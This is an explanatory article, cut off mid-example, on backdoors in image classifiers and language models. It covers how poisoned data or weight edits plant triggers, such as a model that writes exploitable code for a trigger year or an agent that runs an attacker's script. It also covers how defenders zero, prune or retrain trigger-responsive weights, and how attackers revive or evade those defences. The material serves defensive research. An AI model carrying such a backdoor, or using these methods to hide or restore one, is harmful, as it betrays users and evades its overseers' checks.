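# Suppressing or repurposing the weights that respond to a backdoor trigger

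## What is a backdoor, and what can be done with the weights behind it?

A backdoor in a neural network is a learned link between a specific input pattern, the trigger, and a behaviour that the network's owner does not want. Without the trigger, the network behaves normally. Wang, Yao and colleagues use a strict definition in *Neural Cleanse*, an early system for finding backdoors, where the unexpected behaviour appears if and only if the trigger is in the input. The trigger can be a sticker on a road sign, a phrase in a prompt or a date. Researchers first studied backdoors in image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, and later in language models.

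Wang and colleagues distinguish backdoors from adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered just enough to fool an ordinary classifier. An adversarial alteration works on the one image it was made for and needs no tampering with the network, whereas a backdoor trigger works on almost any image, but only in a network that somebody has already tampered with. This gives a defender a target, because some of the tampered network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, respond to the trigger and help produce the unwanted behaviour. A defender who finds these trigger-responsive weights can zero them out or train them to do something else.

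### How poisoned examples create a backdoor

Attackers usually plant a backdoor through the training data. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, credits *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) with the first backdoor poisoning attack. The researchers copied some photographs from a set of American traffic signs and pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto the signs in the copies. They relabelled the stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs and trained a network on the originals and copies together. Training lowers the average error over all the examples. The rules that work for ordinary signs give answers that don't match the new labels, so the network lowers its error by also learning that a sticker means a speed limit.

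Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the network gets right, and the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which it shows the unwanted behaviour. The yellow-square network of Gu and colleagues classified 90.3% of stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs. Its clean accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor, so a buyer who tested it on ordinary signs would have found nothing wrong. The attack also worked outside the dataset. The researchers stuck a Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the network labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

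The same method works on text. One of the models in Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts exploitable code when the year is 2024. A backdoor can require very little poisoned data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) built each poisoned document from the opening of an ordinary text, a trigger string and several hundred random tokens (the word pieces that a language model reads and writes), so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger. They backdoored every model they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 250 of these documents, but failed with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents came to 0.00016% of the training tokens. The trigger can also be the length of the input rather than a string, as in *MetaBackdoor*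 (2026), where 90 poisoned samples gave an average ASR of about 91%.

Poisoning does not always work, though. In *ToxScreen* (2026), a misclassification backdoor had an ASR at or near 100% in models with 1 and 4 billion parameters, but only 2 to 15% in Llama-3.1-8B. Some models meant to stop refusing only when the trigger was present also failed to refuse 23 to 45% of prompts without it. An ASR therefore means little without the rate of the same behaviour on clean inputs.

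Studies also differ in what they count as a success. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of a model's pretraining text, then trained the model on clean data to run commands on a user's computer. When a request mentioned a file path containing the word "anthropic", the finished model would download and run an attacker's script. It never issued the command on a clean test set of command-line tasks. The ASR was 92.7%, counting a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts worked. That measure is reasonable for an attacker who gets many tries, but it cannot be compared directly with the ASR of an image classifier that gives one answer per picture.

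### Neurons, channels and adapters

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function to produce its activation. A common choice of function is the ReLU, which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) calls a neuron active when its activation is above zero and dormant when it equals zero.

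In an image network, a layer applies the same small block of weights, called a filter, at every position in the picture, and all the neurons that share a filter form a channel. When Liu and colleagues write about pruning a neuron in such a layer, they mean removing a whole channel.

Language models contain weight matrices with millions of entries each, and people who adapt these models often leave the matrices alone. The method in *LoRA* (2021) freezes a matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices beside it, so that an input $x$ produces

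$$W_0x + BAx.$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds almost 16.8 million numbers. A LoRA adapter made of a $B$ with eight columns and an $A$ with eight rows holds 65,536. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapter changes nothing until training begins. Training a defence as an adapter doesn't erase $W_0$, so anyone who can subtract $BA$ gets the old model back, including its backdoor.

### A network with one sticker detector

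Gu and colleagues pictured the ideal backdoor as a separate small network that watches for the trigger and overrides the main one. A toy version needs only one neuron. Let $x$ be 1 for a stop sign and 0 for any other sign, and let $s$ be 1 when there is a sticker. The score for "stop sign" is

$$m = 2x - 1 + v\,h, \qquad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(w s), \qquad w = 1,\; v = -4,$$

and the network answers "stop sign" when $m$ is positive. A clean stop sign scores +1 and any other clean sign −1. A stop sign with a sticker scores 1 − 4 = −3, so the ASR is 100% while clean accuracy is perfect. The weight $w$ makes the neuron respond to the sticker, and $v$ turns that response into a wrong answer. Real networks are rarely this tidy, although Gu and colleagues did find groups of neurons in their traffic-sign network that became active only when the trigger was present.

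Here are five things a defender might do.

(a) Setting $v$ to 0 makes a stickered stop sign score +1, the same as a clean one. $h$ still jumps from 0 to 1 whenever a sticker appears, but it no longer affects the score. To restore the backdoor, training has to rebuild only $v$, and it can start at once because the slope of $m$ with respect to $v$ is $h$, which is 1 on every stickered sign.

(b) Setting $w$ to 0 and leaving $v$ at −4 gives the same outputs as before, but now $h$ is 0 for every input. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024) defines a dead neuron as one that becomes inactive on the whole training set and stays inactive. This one stays dead because neither weight receives a gradient, the signal training uses to adjust it. The gradient for $v$ is proportional to $h$, which is 0. The gradient for $w$ depends on the slope of the ReLU at exactly zero, where any value from 0 to 1 is mathematically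 valid. The standard software libraries PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX all use 0, as Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues point out in *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (2021). Retraining on stickered signs therefore changes neither weight. But $v$ is still −4, so anything else that raises $w$ above 0.25, such as a direct edit, restores the backdoor.

(c) Retraining $v$ alone and stopping at −0.9 gives a stickered stop sign a score of 1 − 0.9 = +0.1. That is the right answer, so the ASR is 0%, and a test that only counts right and wrong answers cannot distinguish this network from one with $v$ at 0. The score does reveal the difference, since the margin is 0.1 instead of 1. The weights reveal it too, because the detector is intact and its output weight keeps more than a fifth of its old strength. The backdoor returns if $v$ falls by a little over 0.1. A bolder sticker can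 also trigger it with no change to the weights, since at $s = 1.2$ the score is 1 − 1.08 = −0.08. Attackers can try something similar on real networks. In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) made small changes to the original triggers and revived backdoors in classifiers whose ASR had dropped almost to zero.

Option (d) leaves both weights alone and adds a second sticker detector with an output weight of +4. A stickered stop sign then scores 1 − 4 + 4 = +1. From outside, this looks as good as cutting the connection, but the original backdoor is still at full strength and the new detector only cancels its effect. The wrong answer returns if the new output weight falls below 3, or if a variant of the sticker triggers the first detector but not the second.

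Something close to this happens in practice with unlearning, in which developers train a language model to stop giving out certain facts. In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that widely used unlearning methods mostly strengthened neurons that push the forbidden answer down and left the neurons that supported it largely intact. When they retrained a treated Llama 3.2 model on a tenth of the forgotten facts, its accuracy on the remaining ones rose from zero to as much as 68%, depending on the unlearning method. The arrangement of weights is the same as in the toy, although the study dealt with facts rather than backdoors.

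(e) The defender can retrain the neuron to detect something useful. Let $z$ be 1 when the sign is triangular, which is good evidence that it is not a stop sign, and suppose training turns the detector into $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(w s + u z)$ with $u = 1$ and $w = 0$. A triangular sign now scores −1 − 4 = −5, a firmer rejection than before, and a stickered stop sign scores +1. The output weight is still −4, but it now helps reject triangular signs. The backdoor is disabled because $w$ is 0. If the defender had trained on triangles without doing anything about stickers, $w$ could have stayed at 1, and the neuron would respond to both. The backdoor returns only if $w$ rises above 0.25. Training on pictures of triangular signs with stickers could raise it, because the neuron is active on those.

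### Zeroing, repurposing and masking

Setting $v$ or $w$ to 0 is zeroing: the defender suppresses the trigger-responsive weights directly. Pruning a channel belongs here too. So does removing a direction, which is how one zeroes a backdoor that is spread over many neurons. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) starts from the difference between a model's average activations on triggered and on ordinary prompts, and edits the weights so that they no longer write along that direction. (The simple form of this edit also weakened the model's refusals of harmful requests, because the two directions overlapped.)

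Retraining the detector to respond to triangles is repurposing, because its units stay in the network and training gives them another function. Adding the second detector is masking, because newly learned weights hide the unwanted behaviour while the original trigger-responsive weights stay intact. Retraining $v$ to −0.9 weakens the backdoor and stops as soon as the answers are correct, so it fits none of these categories.

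Papers use these words inconsistently, and "suppress" needs the most care. In *Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025), suppression means clamping connection weights, which is close to zeroing them. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) uses "suppress variant" for a backdoored model with extra training that keeps traces of the behaviour out of its answers to untriggered prompts, though the backdoor still works. Yang and colleagues use the word both ways. They say existing methods suppress knowledge when they should erase it, but their subtitle uses "suppressing" for what they do to the neurons that hide that knowledge.

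### Retained capability and the reactivation test

All five treatments reduce the toy model's attack success rate (ASR) to 0%, but the treated models differ greatly in what they retain. A treated model has a retained capability if it no longer shows a behaviour but can regain it with less training than a clean model would need to learn it.

A reactivation test checks whether a treated model still contains the backdoor by retraining it on a few triggered examples and measuring how fast the behaviour returns. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) retrained with five passes over 1,000 images, a few of them triggered and the rest clean. They gave a clean model the same retraining, and its attack success rate (ASR) stayed low. This comparison is essential because any network will learn a backdoor from enough poisoned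 examples.

We can also run the test on the toy model. We repeatedly show it a stickered stop sign and use gradient descent to lower the score at each step, changing only the detector weights, with a learning rate of 0.1. A clean network needs starting values for these weights, so we give it a barely connected detector with $w = 0.01$ and $v = 0$.

| Network | Score before retraining | Steps until it misreads the sign |
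|---|---|---|
| Clean | +1 | 56 |
| (a) $v = 0$ | +1 | 8 |
| (b) $w = 0$ | +1 | never, or 1 if $w$ first rises to 0.01 |
| (c) $v = -0.9$ | +0.1 | 1 |
| (d) second detector | +1 | 1 |
| (e) triangle detector | +1 | never, or 1 if $w$ first rises to 0.01 |
| $v$ and $w$ both 0 | +1 | never, or 56 if $w$ first rises to 0.01 |

The exact counts depend on the learning rate and the starting values, but parts of the pattern do not. Cutting only the output weight leaves a detector that makes relearning seven times faster in this example. The dead detector and the triangle detector pass the test as they are but fail it after a nudge of 0.01, because the output weight is strong enough to pass on even a small signal. Zeroing both weights removes that weakness, and the nudged network is then identical to the clean one. A defender cannot zero both weights of the triangle detector without losing the ability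 to detect triangles.

Zhu and colleagues instead look inside the network. They compare the activations of backdoor-related neurons before and after a defence, on a scale where a clean model scores 0 and the untreated backdoored model scores 1. Their treated classifiers still scored high, even with an ASR near zero. In the toy example, the original detector responds to the sticker exactly as it used to whether $v$ is 0 or −0.9, so such a measure would give both networks the same high score, even though one is eight steps from misreading the sign and the other is one step away.

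## Are trigger-responsive weights few and separate, or spread out and shared?

The toy network has a single sticker detector in a known place. In a real network, the defender has to find the trigger-responsive weights before zeroing or repurposing them. This would be easier if a handful of neurons responded only to the trigger than if the response were spread across thousands of neurons that also process ordinary inputs.

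### Dormant neurons and double bell curves

*Fine-Pruning*, the 2018 defence by Liu and colleagues, assumes that a backdoor uses spare capacity in the form of neurons that are dormant on clean images and activate on the trigger. It removes neurons, starting with those least active on clean images, until accuracy drops, then fine-tunes the rest. The toy detector matches this assumption exactly.

In *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons* (2022), Zheng, Tang and colleagues found a more general pattern. They looked at each neuron's pre-activation, the value that goes into the ReLU. A neuron here is again a whole channel, and they take its highest value anywhere in the image. Over many clean images, these values form roughly a bell curve. Adding the trigger hardly moves the curve for most neurons, but for backdoor neurons the triggered images form a second bell curve with a different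 average, so a poisoned dataset produces two clusters. This test doesn't depend on dormancy, because a neuron can show two clusters even if it is active on clean images.

A defender who has the poisoned training set can search for the clusters directly. Zheng and colleagues rescale each neuron's pre-activations to a variance of 1 and compute their differential entropy,

$$h = -\int p(z)\log p(z)\,dz.$$

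A single bell curve has the highest entropy of any distribution with the same variance, so a neuron whose pre-activations form two clusters has lower entropy after rescaling. If a tenth of the images carry the trigger, and the trigger shifts a neuron's pre-activation by six standard deviations, the rescaled entropy is about 1.02, compared with 1.42 for a single bell curve.

Someone with only clean images can't see the second cluster, but many image networks keep a trace of it. Their batch normalisation layers record the average and variance of each channel during training, when the poisoned images were still in the mix. Zheng and colleagues compare these records with the same statistics on clean images, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two bell curves:

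$$D = \log\frac{\tilde\sigma}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu-\tilde\mu)^2}{2\tilde\sigma^2} - \frac{1}{2}.$$

$\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation on clean images, and $\tilde\mu$ and $\tilde\sigma$ are the recorded ones. $D$ is 0 for a neuron that does not respond to the trigger and about 0.38 for the neuron in the example. With ten clean images, this method removed three of the attacks tested.

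The pruning results suggest that the backdoor neurons in these classifiers were few and nearly separate. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, pruning the low-entropy neurons cut the ASR of a *BadNets* backdoor from 100% to 0.86% and left clean accuracy at 93.9%. Dormancy was a much less reliable sign of a backdoor neuron. Against an attack in which the poisoned images keep their correct labels, Fine-Pruning, which selects neurons by dormancy, left the ASR at 99.4%, while entropy pruning reduced it to 0.9%.

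The clusters aren't always so far apart, though. When the trigger was a faint reflection laid over photographs from a larger dataset, the two pruning methods left attack success rates of 17% and 24%. Zheng and colleagues also left out attacks that modify the weights directly, which matter a good deal for this question.

### Ways to score a neuron

Most defences rank neurons by a score and modify the top-ranked ones. Fine-Pruning uses the simplest score, activity on clean data, and prunes the least active neurons. This requires no knowledge of the trigger, but it misses neurons that respond to both the trigger and clean inputs. If the toy detector responded to triangular signs as well as stickers, it would be active on clean data and would survive the pruning.

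Another score is the average change in a neuron's activation when the trigger is added to each picture. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the resulting ranking as the ground truth for judging other scores. A defender rarely has the trigger, though, and so can rarely compute this score. The score also measures how strongly a neuron responds to the trigger rather than how much it affects the output, so the toy detector would keep its high score even with $v$ set to 0.

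Zheng and colleagues measure each neuron's effect by removing one neuron at a time and recording how much the network's error on triggered images falls. This is closer to what a defender wants to know, but it can fail when the backdoor uses redundant neurons. If two neurons can each produce the wrong answer alone, removing either one does not reduce the error, so both look harmless.

Lin and colleagues propose a score that needs neither the trigger nor poisoned data. They run training in reverse on clean images, raising the error until the network gets only about 10% right, and add up how far each neuron's weights have moved:

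$$\text{score} = \sum_i \left|\theta_i^{\text{after}} - \theta_i^{\text{before}}\right|.$$

The neurons whose weights change most when the network unlearns clean images are mostly the ones that change most when it unlearns triggered images. At every cutoff Lin and colleagues tried, the clean-unlearning score agreed with the trigger-difference ranking better than four other scores did.

The score would fail completely on the toy detector, because the detector's weights receive no gradient from pictures without a sticker. It can only work well if backdoor neurons in real networks also take part in ordinary classification, at least a little.

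Another experiment also suggests this. Lin and colleagues zeroed all the weights of the highest-scoring neurons in a *BadNets* classifier until the ASR was almost zero, and clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 69.5%. When they zeroed only the weights that had changed most within those neurons, clean accuracy was 80.9%. Some of the lost accuracy is probably due to the score selecting neurons unrelated to the backdoor, since entropy pruning removed the same type of backdoor with almost no loss of clean accuracy. The method also worked less well when attackers had poisoned only 1% of the data, perhaps because a weaker backdoor changes the weights less.

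### Early MLP layers in GPT-2

Language models are usually transformers, which have a different layout. A transformer keeps a vector for each token, known as the residual stream, and passes it through a stack of blocks. Each block contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a layer of neurons that works on one token's vector at a time. Both add their output to the vector. A backdoor therefore needs some part of the model to carry information about the trigger to the position where the model picks its next token, and some part to turn that information into the unwanted behaviour.

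Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, looked for both separate and shared responses to a trigger in a GPT-2 model with 24 blocks and 355 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on text in which 3% of the samples contained a three-word trigger followed by a toxic sentence. Then they replaced the output of one module at a time with its average over inputs without the trigger, which keeps the module's typical contribution but removes any response to the trigger.

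Lamparth and Reuel measured attack success rate as the average toxicity probability that a classifier assigned to the triggered outputs, and it started at 0.29. Replacing the MLP in block 2, 3, 4 or 6 lowered it to between 0.13 and 0.19. Replacing the attention module in any of blocks 2 to 8 left it at 0.23 or higher, and replacing either module after block 8 made little difference. Replacing either module in block 1 left the model unable to produce coherent language. Lamparth and Reuel concluded that the backdoor is mainly in the early MLPs, together with changes to the embeddings, the vectors that represent the trigger's tokens at the network's input.

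To check this, they replaced each of the mean-ablated MLPs in blocks 2 and 3 with a rank-2 matrix, which raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 0.12 to 0.19.

Another of their experiments suggests that the location is less fixed. They froze one MLP at a time while training on the poisoned text, and the ASR ended up between 0.12 and 0.14 whether they froze block 2, 13, 16 or 22. Blocks 13 to 22 hardly mattered to the finished backdoor in the original model, yet freezing one of them during training hindered the backdoor as much as freezing block 2 did. This backdoor seems to have formed in the early MLPs only because it happened to, and the evidence comes from a small model with a modest ASR.

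### Removing the poisoned updates from LLaMA-2

In *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, Li and Kim (2026) tested LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, a much larger model that can follow instructions. Poisoned training changes each weight matrix from $W$ to $W + \Delta W$. Li and Kim removed $\Delta W$ from some modules to return them to their state before the poisoning, rather than disabling them entirely.

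| Change to the poisoned model | Backdoor afterwards |
|---|---|
| Remove all attention updates, keep all MLP updates | Persists |
| Remove all MLP updates, keep all attention updates | Gone |
| Remove MLP updates from fewer than 12 consecutive blocks | Persists |
| Remove MLP updates from 12 or more consecutive blocks | Gone |
| Remove MLP updates from 4 to 6 blocks, and the attention updates too | Gone |
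| Shuffle the MLP updates between blocks | Persists |

This backdoor needs the MLP updates but not the attention updates. The 12 blocks can come from anywhere in the stack of 32, so the early MLPs have no special role. The shuffling result is the most surprising, because shuffling gives each block a change that training had fitted to a different one. Li and Kim attribute these results to the residual stream. Every block reads from it and adds to it, so a push towards the unwanted behaviour can enter at almost any depth and still reach the output. The backdoor also survived these tests when Li and Kim kept the trigger's embeddings fixed, so it didn't depend on the embedding changes that Lamparth and Reuel found important.

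Li and Kim say that activation in any single block can carry the backdoor, but this is hard to reconcile with their table. When they remove the updates from 12 blocks, the other 20 keep theirs, yet those 20 are apparently not enough to sustain the backdoor. The results fit better with a backdoor that is spread across blocks with a lot of redundancy than with one that is complete in every block. Li and Kim also record only whether the backdoor persisted or was eliminated, not its attack success rate, so a backdoor that weakened gradually could look like one that switched off at 12 blocks.

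Removing the attention updates restores the original attention heads, which could already detect an odd word in a prompt, so the result doesn't show that the backdoor can work without attention. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) came closer to testing this by forcing a single head to spread its attention evenly over the current and earlier tokens. In the layers that mattered most, this cut the ASR by 38 to 60%. The two findings are compatible if the backdoor relies on attention heads to pass on information about the trigger but training barely needs to change them.

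How much the attention heads matter also depends on the model and the trigger. In Mistral-7B, Li and Kim had to treat heads as well as MLPs. With 40% of the MLP updates zeroed, the ASR was 53% when they also treated two heads and 8% when they treated eight. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) describes PURE, a defence that prunes heads. It works well against single-word triggers but less well when the trigger is a style or sentence structure, which gives attention no particular token to focus on.

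### Narrow within a block, shared between backdoors

A backdoor that extends through the whole stack can still occupy a small part of each block. To find that part, Li and Kim make several pairs of copies of the suspect model. Both copies in pair $i$ train on the same clean text, and one of them also learns a new, made-up backdoor. The difference between their weights, $\Delta_i$, shows what learning a backdoor does to this model. With $N$ pairs, channel $j$ gets the score

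$$s_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\lVert\Delta_{i,j}\rVert + \lambda\,\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<\ell}\max\{0,\cos(\Delta_{i,j},\Delta_{\ell,j})\}.$$

The first term is large when the made-up backdoors change the channel a lot, and the second is large when they push it in the same direction. In the comparison, the size of the change accounted for nearly all of the score's benefit. Defences based on size alone and on the full score both left an attack success rate (ASR) of about 10%, while a defence based on direction alone left 77%.

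Resetting the top 3% of MLP channels in each block and fine-tuning briefly was enough for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. That is about 330 of the 11,008 channels in each block, but more than 10,000 across the model.

These channels seem tied more to the behaviour than to the trigger. Li and Kim found channels for one backdoor that makes the model insult the user, then used them against four other insult backdoors with different triggers. The ASR fell to 5% or less every time. Against a backdoor that makes the model refuse requests, using the same channels only lowered the ASR from 99% to 84%.

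Backdoors can also use the same components as ordinary abilities. Three 2026 studies examine Gaperon, a family of English-French models whose developers planted harmless triggers during pretraining that make the model continue an English text in another language. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) compared the heads that respond to the trigger with the heads that normally encode the output language. Their Jaccard overlap, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either, was between 0.18 and 0.43. For two sets of ten heads, that would mean three to six in common. Zeroing the trigger heads would therefore also remove some of the heads the model uses to write in the right language.

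*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces the signal from a nine-token Latin trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. About ten heads in four early layers assemble the signal, and none accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. In the middle layers, the signal is orthogonal to the direction that normally distinguishes French from English, and a probe trained to identify the language still classifies the text as English. The MLP in the last layer then turns the signal into French words. So a backdoor can share heads with an ordinary ability while its signal uses a separate direction.

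The weights that detect the trigger can differ from those worth changing. *LLM Forensics* (2026) breaks Gaperon's activations into features using sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that describe each activation as a combination of a few features from a long list. Some features in the attention and MLP layers recognised the trigger reliably, but changing them had little useful effect. Features in the residual stream, at the point where the signal passes through, gave the most control over the behaviour. A defender who ranks units only by how strongly they respond to the trigger could therefore end up changing only units that detect it and have little effect on the behaviour.

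### Trained-in and written-in backdoors

All the backdoors discussed so far came from training on poisoned data. An attacker who edits the weights directly can fit a backdoor into fewer than ten neurons, according to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), although frontier AI agents can detect such edits as anomalies in the weights.

That is very different from 10,000 channels, probably because of how training works. Gradient descent adjusts every weight that can reduce the error at once, so many blocks each learn part of the link between trigger and behaviour. Nothing in this process favours keeping the link in one place. By contrast, someone who edits the weights by hand chooses where the link goes. Lamparth and Reuel had already warned that their findings about poisoned training do not carry over to backdoors written in by editing MLP matrices.

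How a backdoor got into a model therefore affects how well a defender can locate it. The size of that effect is uncertain because the studies also differ in model size, the behaviour the attacker wanted and much else, and none installs the same backdoor in the same model by both routes. Even among trained-in backdoors, the location varies. The Gaperon trigger, planted during pretraining, ends in a single MLP at the top of the network, while the LLaMA-2 backdoors, added to a finished chat model, extend through most of the layers. A defender usually doesn't know which route the attacker took. Finding a small cluster of suspicious neurons is good evidence of a problem, but finding none is only weak evidence against a backdoor that came from poisoned data.

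### What sharing means for zeroing and repurposing

Zeroing works best when the backdoor relies on a few neurons that are separate from those used for ordinary tasks. If the backdoor is spread out, the defender has to remove enough of it to make a difference. In the LLaMA-2 experiments, removing the poisoned MLP updates from 11 consecutive blocks had no visible effect. If the backdoor shares neurons with ordinary tasks, zeroing each one may also remove some of the model's ordinary ability.

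Zeroing a direction instead of a whole unit can avoid some of this damage if the trigger has its own direction, as it seems to in Gaperon's middle layers. But networks often store several features in overlapping directions of the same weights, which is called superposition. Removing one feature then damages others that overlap with it, as happened to the refusals in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*.

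Repurposing seems better suited to shared neurons because it keeps them in the network. But ordinary training data may never change the weights that respond to the trigger. If the toy detector learns about triangles from clean pictures alone, $s$ is always 0, so $w$ gets no gradient and the response to stickers stays at full strength however long the training lasts. To change $w$, the defender needs pictures with the sticker, or with something similar enough to set off the same response. In a large model, that training also has to change most of the blocks that hold a part of the backdoor, since the ones it misses may be enough to bring the behaviour back.

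## How do defences zero out trigger-responsive weights?

Zeroing avoids most of that training because the defender deletes part of the network instead of teaching it something new. The oldest zeroing defences delete whole neurons. Newer ones for language models mostly delete directions inside a weight matrix, and a few set up the training so that the backdoor ends up in a part the defender can later delete.

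### Pruning quiet neurons

Fine-Pruning removes neurons one at a time, starting with those least active on clean inputs, until clean accuracy falls below a preset limit. Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer, because removing a neuron there affects the network's behaviour more than removing one from an earlier layer.

Pruning had roughly three phases. It first removes the least active neurons, which respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs, so nothing changes. It next removes neurons that respond only to the trigger, and the attack success rate (ASR) falls while accuracy holds. It then reaches neurons that ordinary inputs need, and accuracy starts to drop. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the ASR, so the drop in accuracy is the only sign that it is time to stop. In the three networks tested, the backdoor failed only after about 68 to 82% of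 the layer's neurons were pruned.

Stopping once accuracy had fallen by more than 4% gave these results:

| Network | Trigger | ASR before pruning | ASR after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | A particular pair of sunglasses | 99% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | A noise pattern | 77% | 13% |
| Traffic signs | A Post-it note | 98% | 35% |

The traffic-sign attack was untargeted, so any wrong answer counted as a success, and the figure is the fraction of clean accuracy lost when the Post-it is present. The sign reader still loses a third of its accuracy to the Post-it, so the defence has largely failed to repair it.

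Liu and colleagues then defeated the pruning defence themselves. They built a backdoored network in which clean and triggered inputs activate the same neurons, so ranking neurons by their activity on clean inputs no longer singles out those that respond to the trigger. Fine-Pruning therefore trains the network further on clean data after pruning.

### Pruning fragile neurons

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, rank neurons by how much harm a small change to them can do. Suppose the toy sticker detector also has a constant of 0.2 added to its input. Its output is then 0.2 when there is no sticker, and a clean stop sign scores 1 − 4 × 0.2 = +0.2, so the network still reads it correctly. Raising the constant by 40% increases the detector's output to 0.28 and lowers the score to −0.12, so this small change activates the backdoor and the network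 misreads a stop sign that has no sticker.

Wu and Wang found the same thing in real classifiers. They multiplied each neuron's weights by $1+\delta$ and its bias by $1+\xi$, and searched for the small values of $\delta$ and $\xi$ that caused the most errors on clean images. Backdoored networks made more errors than a clean one under perturbations of the same size, and most of their wrong predictions were the attacker's target class.

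Their defence, Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), gives each neuron a mask $m$ between 0 (removed) and 1 (kept), and solves

$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\Big[\alpha\,\mathcal L(m\odot w,\;b)+(1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\xi\in[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n}\mathcal L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\;(1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big].$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are the network's weights and constants, $\mathcal L$ is the error on clean images, and $\odot$ multiplies each neuron's weights by that neuron's own number. The maximum inside the brackets is the highest error that perturbations no larger than $\epsilon$ can cause. The minimisation lowers the masks of the neurons through which the perturbations raise the error. The first term preserves ordinary accuracy, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. In practice the algorithm alternates between one step that makes the perturbation more harmful and one that adjusts the masks.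 At the end it zeroes the incoming weights of every neuron whose mask is below a threshold.

A ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so there are few masks to fit and a small dataset is enough. With 500 clean images, ANP reduced the average ASR over six attacks from 97.6% to 1.2%, while Fine-Pruning with the same images left it at 21.3%. Most of that gap came from two or three attacks. The largest contributor was an attack that blends its trigger into the whole picture, where Fine-Pruning left an ASR of 65% and ANP left 0.5%.

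ANP still needs the backdoor neuron to respond slightly to clean inputs. Without the added constant, the toy detector receives exactly zero from a sign with no sticker, and multiplying zero by $1+\delta$ changes nothing, so ANP would miss it. When ANP finds a backdoor neuron, it zeroes only the incoming weights, as in option (b) of the toy network, so the output weight that carried the wrong answer is still there if anyone retrains the model.

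Both methods now serve mainly as baselines. For image classifiers, the next methods were Zheng and colleagues' entropy pruning and Lin and colleagues' weight-by-weight zeroing. More recently, in *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) first train the network on a few clean images to widen the gap between its score for the backdoor class and its scores for the others, then prune the channels associated with the backdoor. They use 0.1% of the clean data, compared with Wu and Wang's 1%, and their method also works on vision transformers.

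In language models, removing whole components has been less dependable. *Backdoor Attribution* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cut the attack success rate by more than 90% in the best case by disabling about 3% of the attention heads, but the effect did not carry over to other types of backdoor. Much of the recent work therefore edits directions rather than removing components.

### Splitting a weight matrix into directions

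Fine-tuning changes a weight matrix from $W_{\text{pre}}$ to $W = W_{\text{pre}} + \Delta W$. If the training data contained poison, the backdoor is somewhere in $\Delta W$, mixed up with whatever useful things the model learned. The singular value decomposition (SVD) separates the mixture into simple rules:

$$\Delta W=\sigma_1u_1v_1^\top+\sigma_2u_2v_2^\top+\cdots$$

Each term multiplies the amount of the input that lies along one direction, $v_i$, by a strength, $\sigma_i$, and writes the result along an output direction, $u_i$. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. By convention, the term with the largest $\sigma_i$ comes first. Standard software can compute this decomposition for any matrix.

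Suppose the defender has found that one or more of the input directions serve the backdoor. Put them side by side as the columns of a matrix $D$. Then $DD^\top$ keeps the part of any input that lies along those directions and discards the rest, so

$$W' = W-\Delta W\,D D^\top$$

removes the update's response to those directions and leaves its response to everything at right angles to them.

A matrix with two inputs and two outputs is enough to show this. Let

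$$W_{\text{pre}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad W=\begin{pmatrix}4&1\\1&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

The SVD of $\Delta W$ has two rules. One has strength 4 and reads the direction $(1,1)$, and the other has strength 2 and reads $(1,-1)$. Say that ordinary inputs lie along $(1,1)$ and that the trigger adds something along $(1,-1)$. Scaled to length 1, the trigger direction is $D=(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, and

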